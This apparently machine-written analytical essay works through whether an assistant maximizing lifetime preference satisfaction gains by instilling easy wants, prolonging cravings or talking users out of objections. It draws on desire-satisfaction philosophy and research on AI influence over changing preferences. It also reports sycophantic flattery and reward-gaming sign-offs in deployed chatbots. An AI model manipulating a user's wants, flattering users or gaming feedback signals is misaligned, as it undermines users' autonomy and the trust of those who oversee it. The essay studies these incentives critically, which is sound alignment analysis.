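# Would an AI assistant that maximizes lifetime preference satisfaction cultivate wants that are easy to satisfy?

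## What the assistant is assumed to maximize

An AI assistant that works for one person over many years can change that person's wants as well as help satisfy them. Designers usually treat preferences as fixed. They write down or learn what the user prefers, then train the system to deliver as much of it as possible. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is content with it. Whether the assistant has helped her depends on whether one counts her earlier or later preferences.

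One answer is to count all of the user's preferences. The assistant then maximizes the lifetime sum, which is the total of the user's satisfied preferences over a whole life, with stronger and longer-lasting wants counting for more. An assistant can raise this sum by getting people what they want. It can perhaps also raise it by giving them easy wants, which they can almost always satisfy with little effort or money, or by keeping alive a craving, a strong and recurring want that the person may not approve of having. How much incentive the assistant has to shape wants in these ways, and what would remove that incentive, depends on exactly what the sum includes.

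### The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being

The idea comes from the philosophy of well-being, which studies what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. According to desire-fulfilment (or desire-satisfaction) theories, the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires.

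Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) traces the last view from scattered passages in Hobbes and Spinoza to its wide adoption in the twentieth century, especially among economists. A. C. Pigou had used people's desires as a measurable proxy for their states of mind. Later economists left out states of mind and took preference satisfaction to be well-being itself. John Harsanyi defended this as a principle of "preference autonomy", on which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. The theory has an understandable appeal for anyone building an assistant, because a company that adopts it need not decide what a good life is for millions of strangers.

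In the standard form of the theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants happens, even if they never learn of it. If someone wants their friends not to mock them behind their back, and the friends do, that desire is frustrated, however pleasant the friendship feels. So the lifetime sum of satisfaction does not measure happiness, although the two will often rise together.

The theory also leaves out desires that a person has only as a means to something else. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player in order to hear a band. Hearing the band benefits the person, but turning on the CD player is not an additional benefit. Without this restriction, an assistant could multiply its score by breaking one goal into fifty steps and getting credit for each.

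### From satisfied wants to a single number

There are two main ways to judge a life by the person's desires. One considers global preferences, which are about the person's life, or a large part of it, as a whole. The other, which Parfit called "summative", adds up a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, with the size of the number depending on the desire's intensity. Parfit went on to reject summative theories, partly because of a case about an addictive drug. Adding the numbers requires comparing the strengths of different desires. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because doubling every strength doubles every total and leaves the ranking of lives unchanged.

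With a factor for time, the lifetime sum is

V = Σ w × d × s

where the sum runs over every want the person has in the course of their life. Here w is the strength of the want, d is the number of years for which the person holds it, and s is the degree of satisfaction, from −1 for complete frustration to +1 for complete satisfaction. The result is in units of strength times years.

Often nobody knows in advance whether a want will be satisfied. If a satisfied want counts as +1, an unsatisfied one counts as −1, and the probability of satisfaction is p, then the expected satisfaction is p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. A want that is certain to be satisfied scores 1, one that has no chance scores −1, and one with an even chance scores 0.

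The position of the zero matters because the assistant can influence what its user wants. If the list of wants and the time each one lasts were fixed, measuring satisfaction from 0 to 1 instead would shift and shrink every total in the same way, and the best course of action would stay the same. When the list can change, the two scales give the assistant different incentives. With the zero at even odds, a want that will probably fail subtracts from the total, so the assistant gains by talking the user out of it. This gain is the removal incentive. On the scale from 0 to 1, no want subtracts anything, so the assistant would never gain merely by removing one. Parfit's use of negative numbers for unfulfilled desires supports the scale from −1 to +1.

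### Scoring each moment by the wants of that moment

Scoring each moment by what the user wants at the time gives the same total as scoring the user's whole life. A designer might prefer to score moments, which sounds like a humbler objective.

A grid with one row for each want and one column for each year shows why. A cell contains w × s if the person holds that want in that year, and 0 otherwise. Each row adds up to w × d × s, and the rows together add up to V. Each column adds up to the score for one year, based on the wants held in that year. The columns together also add up to V, because they contain the same cells. This remains true if a want grows stronger or weaker over time, in which case w varies from cell to cell. Anyone who scores moments and adds up the scores is therefore already weighting wants by duration, without needing a separate principle.

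Heathwood (2006) gives a case that works this way in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. A man wants to play pushpin, a trivial game, but the desire will last only one more day, and for the rest of his life he will want poetry. If we must give him one or the other permanently, poetry is better for him, because getting what he wants at the time, year after year, far outweighs a day's frustration.

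Carroll and colleagues formally define the moment-by-moment objective and call it "real-time reward". They write θ<sub>t</sub> for a person's state of mind at time t, including their preferences, and R<sub>θt</sub> for the score a person in that state would give to what happens at t. The objective is the sum of R<sub>θt</sub> over all times. The intuition is that the present self is the one living through the present moment, so it should judge that moment. The lifetime sum is the special case in which the score at each moment is the strength of each want the person has then times its satisfaction, added over all those wants.

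The grid assumes that a satisfied desire benefits a person at the time of the desire. A craving for something sweet may be satisfied the same evening, but a person can want a long project to succeed for years before the result arrives. The lifetime sum credits or debits all those years with the eventual result. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, surveys this view among others and rejects it for desires about the future. Gary, at twenty-one, longs to live in Japan. By thirty he has lost all interest, and then his employer posts him there. Most people would not say that the posting made his life better, yet the formula would count his years of longing as satisfied.

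Heathwood's 2005 theory avoids this result by requiring that the desire and its object exist at the same time. How long a person wants something before getting it makes no difference. A ten-year ambition would then score only for the time when the person has achieved it and still wants it, while an evening craving would keep its full score. The choice of theory therefore matters mostly for long-held wants, which tend to be the ones people care about most.

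The reason to weight desires by duration is that an aim someone has held for decades seems more a part of their life than an equally strong whim that is gone by morning. Heathwood reports that desire theorists nearly all agree that strength matters but agree much less about duration, and Parfit suspected that counting how long a past desire lasted was a weakness in a theory.

### How close current training comes

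The lifetime sum is a model for analysis. No developer has reported training a system to maximize it, and nobody can yet measure its terms over a whole life. Several training practices move toward it by rewarding a system for signs that its users are getting what they want, over increasingly long time horizons.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) implicitly pursue real-time reward, since each click expresses what the user wants at the moment of clicking. They acknowledge that the match depends on some simplification. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, starts from an ideal objective that adds up a reward of 1 each time the user returns and stays active,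 with later rewards discounted. Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the company rewards behavior that predicts them, such as saving and downloading images deeper in a session, and penalizes images that people open and abandon within about a second.

Another Pinterest reward, which is relevant to the creation of wants, is given when a user engages with an item unlike any of their established interests. The reasoning is that people keep coming back partly because they find new uses for the site. In the live test, the engineers doubled the weight of such items in training, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. The effect was small, and an interest missing from Pinterest's records may be one the user already had. Still, a system with this reward is rewarded for engagement with interests for which it had no earlier evidence.

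The link is looser for chatbots. In the standard training method, people compare finished responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues place this method nearer to other objectives, based on a judgment after the fact or on a single step. But companies have begun to add signals from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would mark a response with a heart, which users do for only about one response in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because a user's hearts on the first day correlated with still being active in the second week. In live tests, the trained models drew up to 28% more hearts. When pushed too far, the training also produced repetitive affectionate sign-offs, which attract hearts but are otherwise of little use.

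OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in future. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training assistants on real conversations, guided by each user's long-term history and comments, and eventually updating them continually while in use. Both changes would extend the period the objective covers, bringing it closer to a lifetime sum.

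All these signals record what a user does or says. At best, they show that the user believes they are getting what they want. (Heathwood's 2006 paper defends a version of the desire theory on which that belief is what counts, but this is a minority position.) A system trained on them can therefore go wrong by gaming the measurement, as the affectionate sign-offs show. The lifetime sum sets that problem aside by assuming that the assistant scores every want correctly. Any remaining bad incentives must then come from the objective itself, so better measurement would not remove them.

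### A worked example

Suppose a user has 40 years left to live and two wants. The first, of strength 8, is to write a good novel. They will hold this want for 10 years, by which time they will have succeeded or failed. Their chance of success is 0.5 alone and 0.75 if the assistant helps with drafts and structure. The second want is an evening craving for sweets, of strength 5, which they always satisfy and which will fade in 2 years without intervention.

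These wants, with these lifespans, form the no-assistant baseline, which is how the user's preferences would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues likewise define an AI system's influence relative to how a person's preferences would have evolved under a policy of constant inaction. If the assistant helps with the novel without influencing the user's wants, it changes only how well those wants are satisfied.

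| Want | Strength | Years held | Satisfaction alone | Satisfaction with help | Score alone | Score with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good novel | 8 | 10 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Evening sweets | 5 | 2 | +1 | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | | 10 | 50 |

With the assistant's help, satisfaction for the novel is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the novel contributes 8 × 10 × 0.5 = 40. The sweets contribute 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, which brings the baseline total to 50. The assistant's help accounts for 40 of that total.

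Scoring year by year gives the same total of 50. In each of the first two years, the user gets 4 points from the novel and 5 from the sweets, which makes 18 over the two years. Each of the next eight years adds 4 points from the novel alone, for another 32. The last thirty years add nothing because the example omits the hundreds of other wants a real person would have. It assumes that those wants contribute the same amount whatever the assistant does, so omitting them doesn't affect any comparison.

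The assistant has two other options. It could induce a taste for a daily word puzzle, a mild want of strength 2 that the user would hold for all 40 years and could always satisfy. This would be a created want, one the user has only because of what the assistant did, and any points the assistant gains by creating it are its creation incentive. Or it could keep the craving for sweets at its present strength for the full 40 years, perhaps by mentioning dessert at the right time each evening. The points gained by making an existing want last longer are the prolonging incentive. Neither option affects progress on the novel, so the assistant can do either while giving the same help with the book.

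## Calculating the gain from creating an easily met want

An assistant that gives its user a new want adds a row to the grid of wants and years, and the row is worth w × d × s. Two costs count against it. Bringing the want about may take time that the assistant could have spent helping with something else, or annoy a user who dislikes being prodded. Call this loss K. The new want may also draw time, money or attention away from the user's other wants, so that they go less well. Call this loss L. With everything in units of strength times years, the creation incentive is

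G = w × d × s − K − L

and creating the want pays whenever G is positive.

For the daily word puzzle, w × d × s is 2 × 40 × 1 = 80. K and L are zero in this example, so the gain is the full 80. Helping with the novel adds only 40. An assistant with time for both would do both, bringing the lifetime total to 130. With time for only one, it would introduce the puzzle and leave the user to write the novel without help.

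The mild want to do puzzles yields a larger gain than the serious ambition to write a novel, even though strength times duration is 80 for both (2 × 40 and 8 × 10). Help raises the novel's satisfaction only from 0 to 0.5, because much of what makes a novel good is beyond the assistant's control, while the puzzle's satisfaction reaches 1. This will often happen, because the wants a person still needs help with tend to be hard to satisfy, while an assistant can choose new wants that are easy.

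If a want with even odds of being satisfied scores zero, the assistant has no reason to give users hopeless ambitions. Suppose it could instil a wish for film stardom, of strength 8, that lasts 40 years and has a one-in-ten chance of coming true. The wish would score 8 × 40 × (−0.8) = −256. On the scale from 0 to 1, it would score 8 × 40 × 0.1 = +32. A designer who adopts the 0-to-1 scale to stop the assistant from talking users out of difficult goals therefore gives it a reason to instil wants that are unlikely to be satisfied.

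The effort needed to induce a want depends on the user's existing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research on how people come to value the things they have chosen. Choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. A mild taste for something the user has no settled view about is therefore among the easiest wants to create. For example, a few puzzles over breakfast might be enough to give the user a taste for puzzles.

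### Lifespan, fading and attention

Help with the novel is worth 40 to anyone who has at least ten years left, while the value of the puzzle rises by 2 for each additional year of life. The two are worth the same to a user with 20 years left. The incentive to create lasting wants is therefore strongest with young users.

Tastes also fade. If a want has a probability q of disappearing each year, the expected number of years for which a user with T years left will hold it is (1 − (1 − q)<sup>T</sup>) / q. Multiplying by the puzzle's strength of 2 gives these scores:

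| Years left | No fading | 5% chance of fading each year | 10% chance of fading each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| 20 | 40 | 26 | 18 |
| 40 | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| 60 | 120 | 38 | 20 |

If a want may fade, the gain from creating it cannot exceed its strength divided by the yearly chance of fading. For the puzzle, that limit is 40 at a 5% yearly chance and 20 at 10%, however long the user lives. At either rate, an assistant that had to choose between creating the want for the puzzle and helping with the novel would help with the novel.

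But fading alone never makes creating a want lower the total score. A want that has gone subtracts nothing, and this one earned the maximum score while it lasted. The assistant may also be able to revive it. If each revival subtracts 1 point, and the taste for the puzzle fades in 5% of years, the assistant should expect to revive it about twice in 40 years. The score is then about 78, nearly as high as with no fading.

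Limited attention seems a better safeguard, since a person who spends the morning on puzzles writes less, but it removes the gain only if the chance of writing a good novel drops sharply. Suppose the puzzle lowers that chance from 0.75 to 0.65. The novel's satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and its score from 40 to 24, so L is 16 and the net gain from the puzzle is still 64. For the gain to vanish, the novel's score would have to fall by 80, to −40, which would require the chance of a good novel to drop from 0.75 to 0.25.

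If the user's day is completely full, the assistant has to compare how many points each want adds per hour. Say the novel takes two hours a day. Without that time it is certain to fail and scores −80, and with it (and the assistant's help) it scores 40. The writing time therefore adds 120 points over ten years, or 6 points a year for each daily hour. Ten minutes of puzzles a day adds 2 points a year, which is 12 for each daily hour. People tire of pastimes, so nobody could fill a day with new ones and keep gaining points at this rate. Still, when time is scarce, the calculation favors wants that take little of it, which puts ambitions at a disadvantage.

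### Changing the want instead of changing the world

Desire theories hold that a person's good consists in having their wants satisfied. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued that, in general, such theories allow the fit between a person's wants and the world to be improved by changing either one. Someone who craves expensive wine but can afford only cheap beer would do better with more money, but in principle they would do just as well by coming to want the beer.

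Satisfying an existing want and replacing it with an easily met one can raise the lifetime sum by the same amount. Suppose a person has a taste for wine with a strength of 5 over 40 years, but can afford wine so seldom that satisfaction is −0.8. The taste scores 5 × 40 × −0.8 = −160. An assistant that secures a steady supply of wine raises the score to 200, a gain of 360. Replacing the taste for wine with an equally strong and always satisfied taste for beer also gains 360, of which 160 comes from dropping the wine (the removal incentive) and 200 from adding the beer (the creation incentive). The choice between them then depends on cost, and supplying wine for 40 years costs far more than changing the person's taste.

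Arneson imagined slipping a taste-changing pill into a friend's coffee. If the pill replaces expensive tastes with cheap ones, a simple desire theory implies that it does the friend as much good as a large gift of money would. The friend's lifetime sum of preference satisfaction goes up, though it is disputed whether the friend has really gained. An assistant has no such pill, but it might change a user's tastes through years of daily conversation.

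Arneson allowed for exceptions, because costly tastes sometimes bring in resources. A longing for fine wine might push someone into a better-paid career, and the salary could then satisfy many other wants. Switching to beer would forfeit those gains. That loss is L in the formula, and it would have to exceed 360 for the wine drinker to be better off with the old taste. The exception covers expensive tastes that bring in enough money to make up for their cost, so it doesn't help someone whose unmet ambition earns nothing.

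Another reply is that most people would rather not have their tastes changed without their knowledge, and the lifetime sum can count the frustration of that want too. Suppose the puzzle user wants, with strength 1, not to be steered this way, and would keep that want for 40 years. Steering them changes its satisfaction from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 1 × 40 × 2 = 80 and exactly cancels the gain from the puzzle. So a weak objection can stop the assistant, provided it lasts as long as the new want. If the objection disappears along with the old tastes, it lowers the sum by almost nothing.

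### Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes

The creation condition applies to one want at a time, whereas a trained assistant chooses among long sequences of actions, any of which might change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues developed a model for this, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decision-making in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The problem is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

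A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions instead, one for each state of mind the person can be in. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩, where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of states of mind, A the set of actions, T the transition rule and R<sub>θ</sub> the reward function of a person in state θ. One step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s<sub>t</sub> and the person in state of mind θ<sub>t</sub>.
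2. The assistant takes an action a<sub>t</sub>.
3. The rule T gives the probabilities of the next world state s<sub>t+1</sub> and the next state of mind θ<sub>t+1</sub> together, so one action can change both.
4. Each reward function in the family assigns its own score to what happened, and the scores may disagree.

The model does not specify whose score counts, so the designer has to choose an objective, which assigns a number to the entire history of states, actions and states of mind. Under real-time reward, each step is scored according to θ<sub>t</sub>, the user's state of mind at that step. In the running example, s<sub>t</sub> would describe the state of the manuscript and θ<sub>t</sub> would record whether the user has acquired a taste for puzzles.

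Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it moves the person's states of mind away from the no-assistant baseline. This incentive can exist without intent, even in a system that has no representation of the user's wants, as long as the highest-scoring behavior changes them. A designer can therefore work out whether the incentive exists from the objective and the user's psychology before building the system.

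The model is hard to apply partly because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since all of these affect how a person rates an outcome. Kanwal and Tran propose a version that tracks beliefs separately. They also separate the assistant's actions from how the product's designers present and frame them. If users of a puzzle feature develop a taste for puzzles, this second separation helps distinguish the effect of the trained policy from that of, say, a button on the home screen.

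### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper concerns Bob, who is either in his natural state or has been influenced into being a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him influenced, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once influenced, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

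Bob starts in his natural state, so under real-time reward, natural Bob scores only the first showing and influenced Bob scores the rest. Showing him the material at each of H steps therefore earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10 × H. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system does best to leave him alone. Over three steps, they are 100 and 30, and the best policy is to influence him for any horizon of three or more steps.

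The same creation condition applies here. Converting Bob lowers his lifetime satisfaction by 110 once, because he gets −100 instead of 10. Every later step adds 90. If each step is a day and Bob has 40 years to live, there are 14,600 steps, and his original objection would have to be about 13,000 times stronger to prevent his conversion.

One possible objection is that natural Bob should report a stronger preference. If he detests the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, the −100 should grow with the number of years at stake. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could likewise raise the value he places on staying as he is, and each could keep responding to the other indefinitely. This reply is stronger against scores that people report strategically than against someone who thinks that −100 was the wrong number to begin with, and that losing touch with reality for 40 years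 is worse than losing it for a day. But to reflect that view, the objective would have to let natural Bob score days on which he no longer exists, and real-time reward doesn't allow this.

The numbers also fit a case that many people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, so an AI maximizing real-time reward would influence both people. The calculation shows how strong the incentive is, but a designer needs some other basis for distinguishing Bob's conversion from Diana's workout.

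### When a long horizon makes influence optimal

Bob's case depends on particular numbers. Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a general condition for settings with two states of mind, an original one θ<sub>0</sub> and a changed one θ<sub>1</sub>. The person moves to θ<sub>1</sub> only if the system takes a certain influencing action, and can never move back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an infinitely long run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and state of mind θ. Let s′ be the world state just after the influencing action, and let π<sub>0</sub> stand for any policy that never changes the person. Suppose there is some policy π, and some positive number ε, for which

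r̄(π, s′, θ<sub>1</sub>) − max r̄(π<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) > ε

where the maximum is over all the policies π<sub>0</sub>. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon H, all policies that maximize real-time reward influence the person. In words, if the person would score higher on average with changed preferences than they ever could with their original ones, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them.

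The proof works because the system reaches the influencing action in a fixed number of steps, and any loss during those steps has no effect on an infinite average, while the gain afterwards keeps recurring. Beyond some horizon, the influencing policy is therefore ahead by more than ε × H. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many ways of behaving to compare it with, so a single horizon is long enough for it to beat them all.

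A lifetime objective falls under the theorem because it is a form of real-time reward whose horizon is the rest of the user's life. It does not discount the recurring benefit in later years. A life is finite, however, and the theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be, so we need the creation condition to work that out. With no fading, the puzzle raises the yearly score by 2 for as long as the user lives, so 40 years are enough unless creating the taste lowers the total score by 80 or more. A shorter horizon would weaken this incentive, but incentives for influence with immediate benefits would remain.

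The calculation assumes two states of mind, but real people have far more. As long as doing nothing leaves the user unchanged, adding states can only help the best influencing policy, because the system has more states to move the user into. The assumption that influence always works is also easy to relax in simple cases. If each attempt succeeds three times in ten, and a failed attempt does no lasting harm, the system needs about three attempts on average. That roughly triples the satisfaction the user loses while being influenced and leaves the recurring benefit unchanged.

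Irreversibility matters more, although the incentive can exist without it. If a taste fades for good, the long-run average returns to where it started and the condition fails, which is why the puzzle's score in the table had a ceiling. The condition can also fail if an objection survives the change and lowers the average under the new preferences. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone, but the best policy still influences him, and does so at every step. The incentive requires that the system can sustain the change and that the benefit exceeds what is lost by sustaining it.

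The objective also compares scores given by different versions of the same person. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being changed scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by the same margin. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction totals 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping totals 185. The system overrules a preference the person never loses, because the changed version scores both options higher. An assistant maximizing a lifetime sum could similarly raise its total by making the user want things more intensely, without getting them anything more.

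Carroll and colleagues take this as evidence against real-time reward, and would respect the preference on which both versions agree. On Bykvist's view, a higher score can outweigh such a preference. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) considers someone who could lead either of two lives. If she led the first, she would feel neutral about it, scoring it 0, and would score the second −2. If she led the second, she would score it 6 and the first 8. She would therefore prefer the first life whichever one she led. Bykvist nevertheless holds that the second is better for her, because she would favor it while living it, whereas she would be indifferent to the first while living that one. This view requires the scores of different selves to be comparable, which philosophers dispute.

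Kanwal and Tran conclude more broadly that preference satisfaction, as a goal for AI, cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want. For the lifetime sum, this is literally true whenever the two systems produce the same total.

### Wants that cost nothing to meet

The puzzle takes ten minutes a day, but some wants take no time or effort to satisfy. Whether the assistant can increase lifetime preference satisfaction by creating them depends on what counts as a want.

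Bykvist shows a problem with saying that a person wants something if they prefer having it to not having it, a natural definition for economists and decision theorists, who often work with preferences between pairs of outcomes. You prefer not having a headache to having one, so on this definition you want not to have a headache. Every headache-free hour then contains a satisfied want, which counts as something positively good happening to you. Creating more such wants in order to satisfy them would then make your life better, other things being equal.

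Suppose a want of this kind has strength 1, lasts 40 years and is met on 98% of days. Its satisfaction is 0.96 and it scores about 38, almost as much as all the assistant's help with the novel. Most people already prefer not to have headaches, but an assistant could look for dangers the user has never considered, such as scorpions in shoes or loose roof tiles, and mention them. The user would then come to prefer avoiding them. Twenty such preferences of strength 1, each almost certain to be met, would together score nearly 800. They take up no time and need no further help, so L is close to zero unless the user begins to worry.

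Bykvist's solution is to count something as good for a person only if they favor it, which roughly means that they feel motivated to bring it about, are glad when it happens or see it in a good light. Most of us have a negative attitude toward headaches and a neutral one toward their absence. When a headache ends, we may enjoy the relief rather than the absence itself.

A designer who has only data on preferences can still apply the requirement. Bykvist suggests that a person favors something if they prefer it to something they are indifferent about. The designer could therefore find an outcome the user is indifferent about, such as a stranger's front door being blue rather than green, and check whether the user prefers the outcome in question to that one. By this test, someone who enjoys the daily puzzle favors it, but someone who is neutral about not having a headache doesn't favor being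 without one.

Under this requirement, a satisfied aversion scores 0 and a frustrated one scores less than 0. Creating aversions can therefore never raise the total, and the entire gain of 800 from scorpions and roof tiles disappears. This improves the scoring without sacrificing anything the user cares about.

The puzzle keeps its 80 points, because the user looks forward to it and is glad to solve it. The same goes for the taste for beer and any other easy pleasure the assistant can teach. The assistant may also recover some of the points it lost. If a user learns to delight each morning in having no headache, the user now favors it, and the want counts again. Teaching delight is harder than pointing out a danger, so K is higher, but a benefit that recurs for 40 years can outweigh a large K.

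The requirement could also enlarge the incentive, depending on how the designer scores failure. Bykvist holds that the absence of a good is not in itself bad, and that only the presence of something the person has a negative attitude toward makes a life worse. If the designer scores unmet wants this way, a person who would have loved to be a film star but doesn't mind that it never happened gets 0 for that want rather than −1. The assistant could then gain by creating any positive want with some chance of success, as it could on the scale from 0 to 1.

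Bykvist says the paper's theory does not resolve the problem of creating and satisfying new desires. Bykvist did not offer the positive-attitude requirement as a remedy for manufactured wants.

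## Calculating the gain from prolonging a craving

The user already craves something sweet in the evenings, so the assistant can gain from the craving without creating any new want. It only has to keep the craving from fading. If a want would last d<sub>0</sub> years on the no-assistant baseline and the assistant makes it last d<sub>1</sub> years, the prolonging incentive is

P = w × (d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>0</sub>) × s − K − L

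where K is again the cost of the assistant's effort and L the loss to the user's other wants. Left alone, the craving contributes 10 points. At the same strength for 40 years, it contributes 5 × 40 × 1 = 200. With K and L at zero the gain is 190, compared with 80 for creating the taste for puzzles and 40 for helping with the novel.

The gain is so large because the craving is already strong and the user satisfies it every time, whereas a new pastime usually starts as a mild taste. The assistant can also do a lot to maintain the craving before the losses outweigh the gain. Mentioning dessert every evening still raises total satisfaction as long as the annoyance and lost time subtract less than 5 points over a year.

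Harm to the user's health lowers the lifetime sum. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, explains how, on a desire theory, cancer can be bad for a smoker who doesn't care about it now, because the illness will frustrate later desires and an early death will keep many more from being satisfied. These losses belong in L. If the user's other wants bring in 50 points a year, a habit that took four years off their life would lose more points than it gained. The assistant therefore does best with cravings that do little damage, and the example assumes that the sweets do none.

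Even so, it is odd to credit the assistant with 190 points for this. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still feel like swimming then. Cravings are usually of this kind. When the craving for sweets fades, the user has no frustrated want and no complaint.

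### How strongly the user would have to object

Suppose the user wishes to be rid of the craving. How strong this wish must be to stop the assistant from prolonging the craving depends on whether the wish outlasts the craving. The wish may end when the craving does, as the wish to be cured ends with a cure. If the user instead goes on wanting to be free of the craving, the satisfied wish adds to the score for the remaining 38 years.

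| Strength of the wish | Gain from prolonging, if the wish would end with the craving | Gain from prolonging, if the wish would continue and be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 190 |
| 1 | 152 | 114 |
| 2 | 114 | 38 |
| 3 | 76 | −38 |
| 5 | 0 | −190 |

In the first case, the wish must be as strong as the craving, 5, to cancel the gain. In the second, a strength of 2.5 is enough. Bykvist requires that a person favor something for it to count as good for them. Being free of a craving is then neutral, which raises the threshold back to 5. A real aversion therefore protects the user less under this requirement.

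Both thresholds assume that the user minds the habit all year. Someone who minds only in January holds the wish for a twelfth of the time, so the wish would have to be twelve times as strong. Many people object to their own habits only from time to time but continue them every day.

The assistant might also talk the user out of objecting. If the user's lasting wish has a strength of 3, prolonging the craving loses 38 points. If the assistant first persuades the user to stop minding, the same plan gains 82 points, even after allowing for the satisfaction the wish would have brought. With such persuasion, the lasting wish needs a strength of about 5.3, rather than 2.5, to stop the plan from gaining points.

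### Parfit's addiction case

Parfit used an imagined addiction to argue against summative theories, which add up satisfied desires. Knowing that you accept such a theory, Parfit offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies, so you can inject yourself at once. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

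You would probably decline Parfit's drug, and if he injected you anyway, you would always regret it. But the regret might be mild, because you might only dislike the thought of being addicted to anything and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. Your desire for the drug each morning would be much stronger. If the craving has strength 9 and the wish to be free of it has strength 2, then 40 years of addiction score 360 − 80 = 280. Without the drug, the wish would have scored at most 80, so the addiction raises the lifetime sum by at least 200.

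Parfit finds it implausible that the injection benefits you. You get no pleasure from it, and it doesn't help with anything else you want, so if your life has improved, it can only be because you now have a strong desire and keep satisfying it. The sweets are a less clear example because people enjoy eating them.

A simple repair would be to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain intensely wants not to be in that state. They would also prefer not to have this desire, because on Parfit's view a sensation they didn't mind would not be painful. An assistant following the repaired theory would therefore ignore the desire and count no gain from fetching a painkiller.

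A partial discount has the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allows that regretting a desire is a reason to give it less weight. If the assistant halves the weight of the unwanted craving for sweets, prolonging it still gains 95 points, before subtracting anything for the wish to be rid of it. The same rule would also halve the importance of relieving pain. Parfit says other revisions may work, but prefers to count only global preferences.

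### One long want or a new want each evening

Parfit describes the addict as having a series of desires, one each morning, whereas the calculation for the sweets treated the craving as a single want lasting 40 years. Both descriptions seem natural, but they give very different scores. Suppose the craving for sweets is instead a series of wants, one each evening, and each lasts an hour.

| How the craving counts | Score over 2 years | Score over 40 years | Gain from prolonging |
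|---|---|---|---|
| One want, weighted by duration | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| One want, not weighted by duration | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A new want each evening, weighted by duration | 0.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| A new want each evening, not weighted by duration | 3,650 | 73,000 | 69,350 |

Helping with the novel gains 40 with duration weighting and 4 without it. Dropping the weighting would therefore remove the incentive to prolong the craving if the craving counts as one want, but make that incentive overwhelming if it counts as a new want each evening. A designer has to decide how to count recurring wants before choosing whether to weight them by duration.

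Counting short wants and weighting them by duration seems best when the craving counts only during the hour when the user feels it but the ambition counts day and night. The gain from prolonging the craving is then 7.9, well below the value of help with the novel. But if the ambition also counts only while it is on the user's mind, say for two hours of writing a day, help with the novel is worth just 3.3, so prolonging the craving is again worth more.

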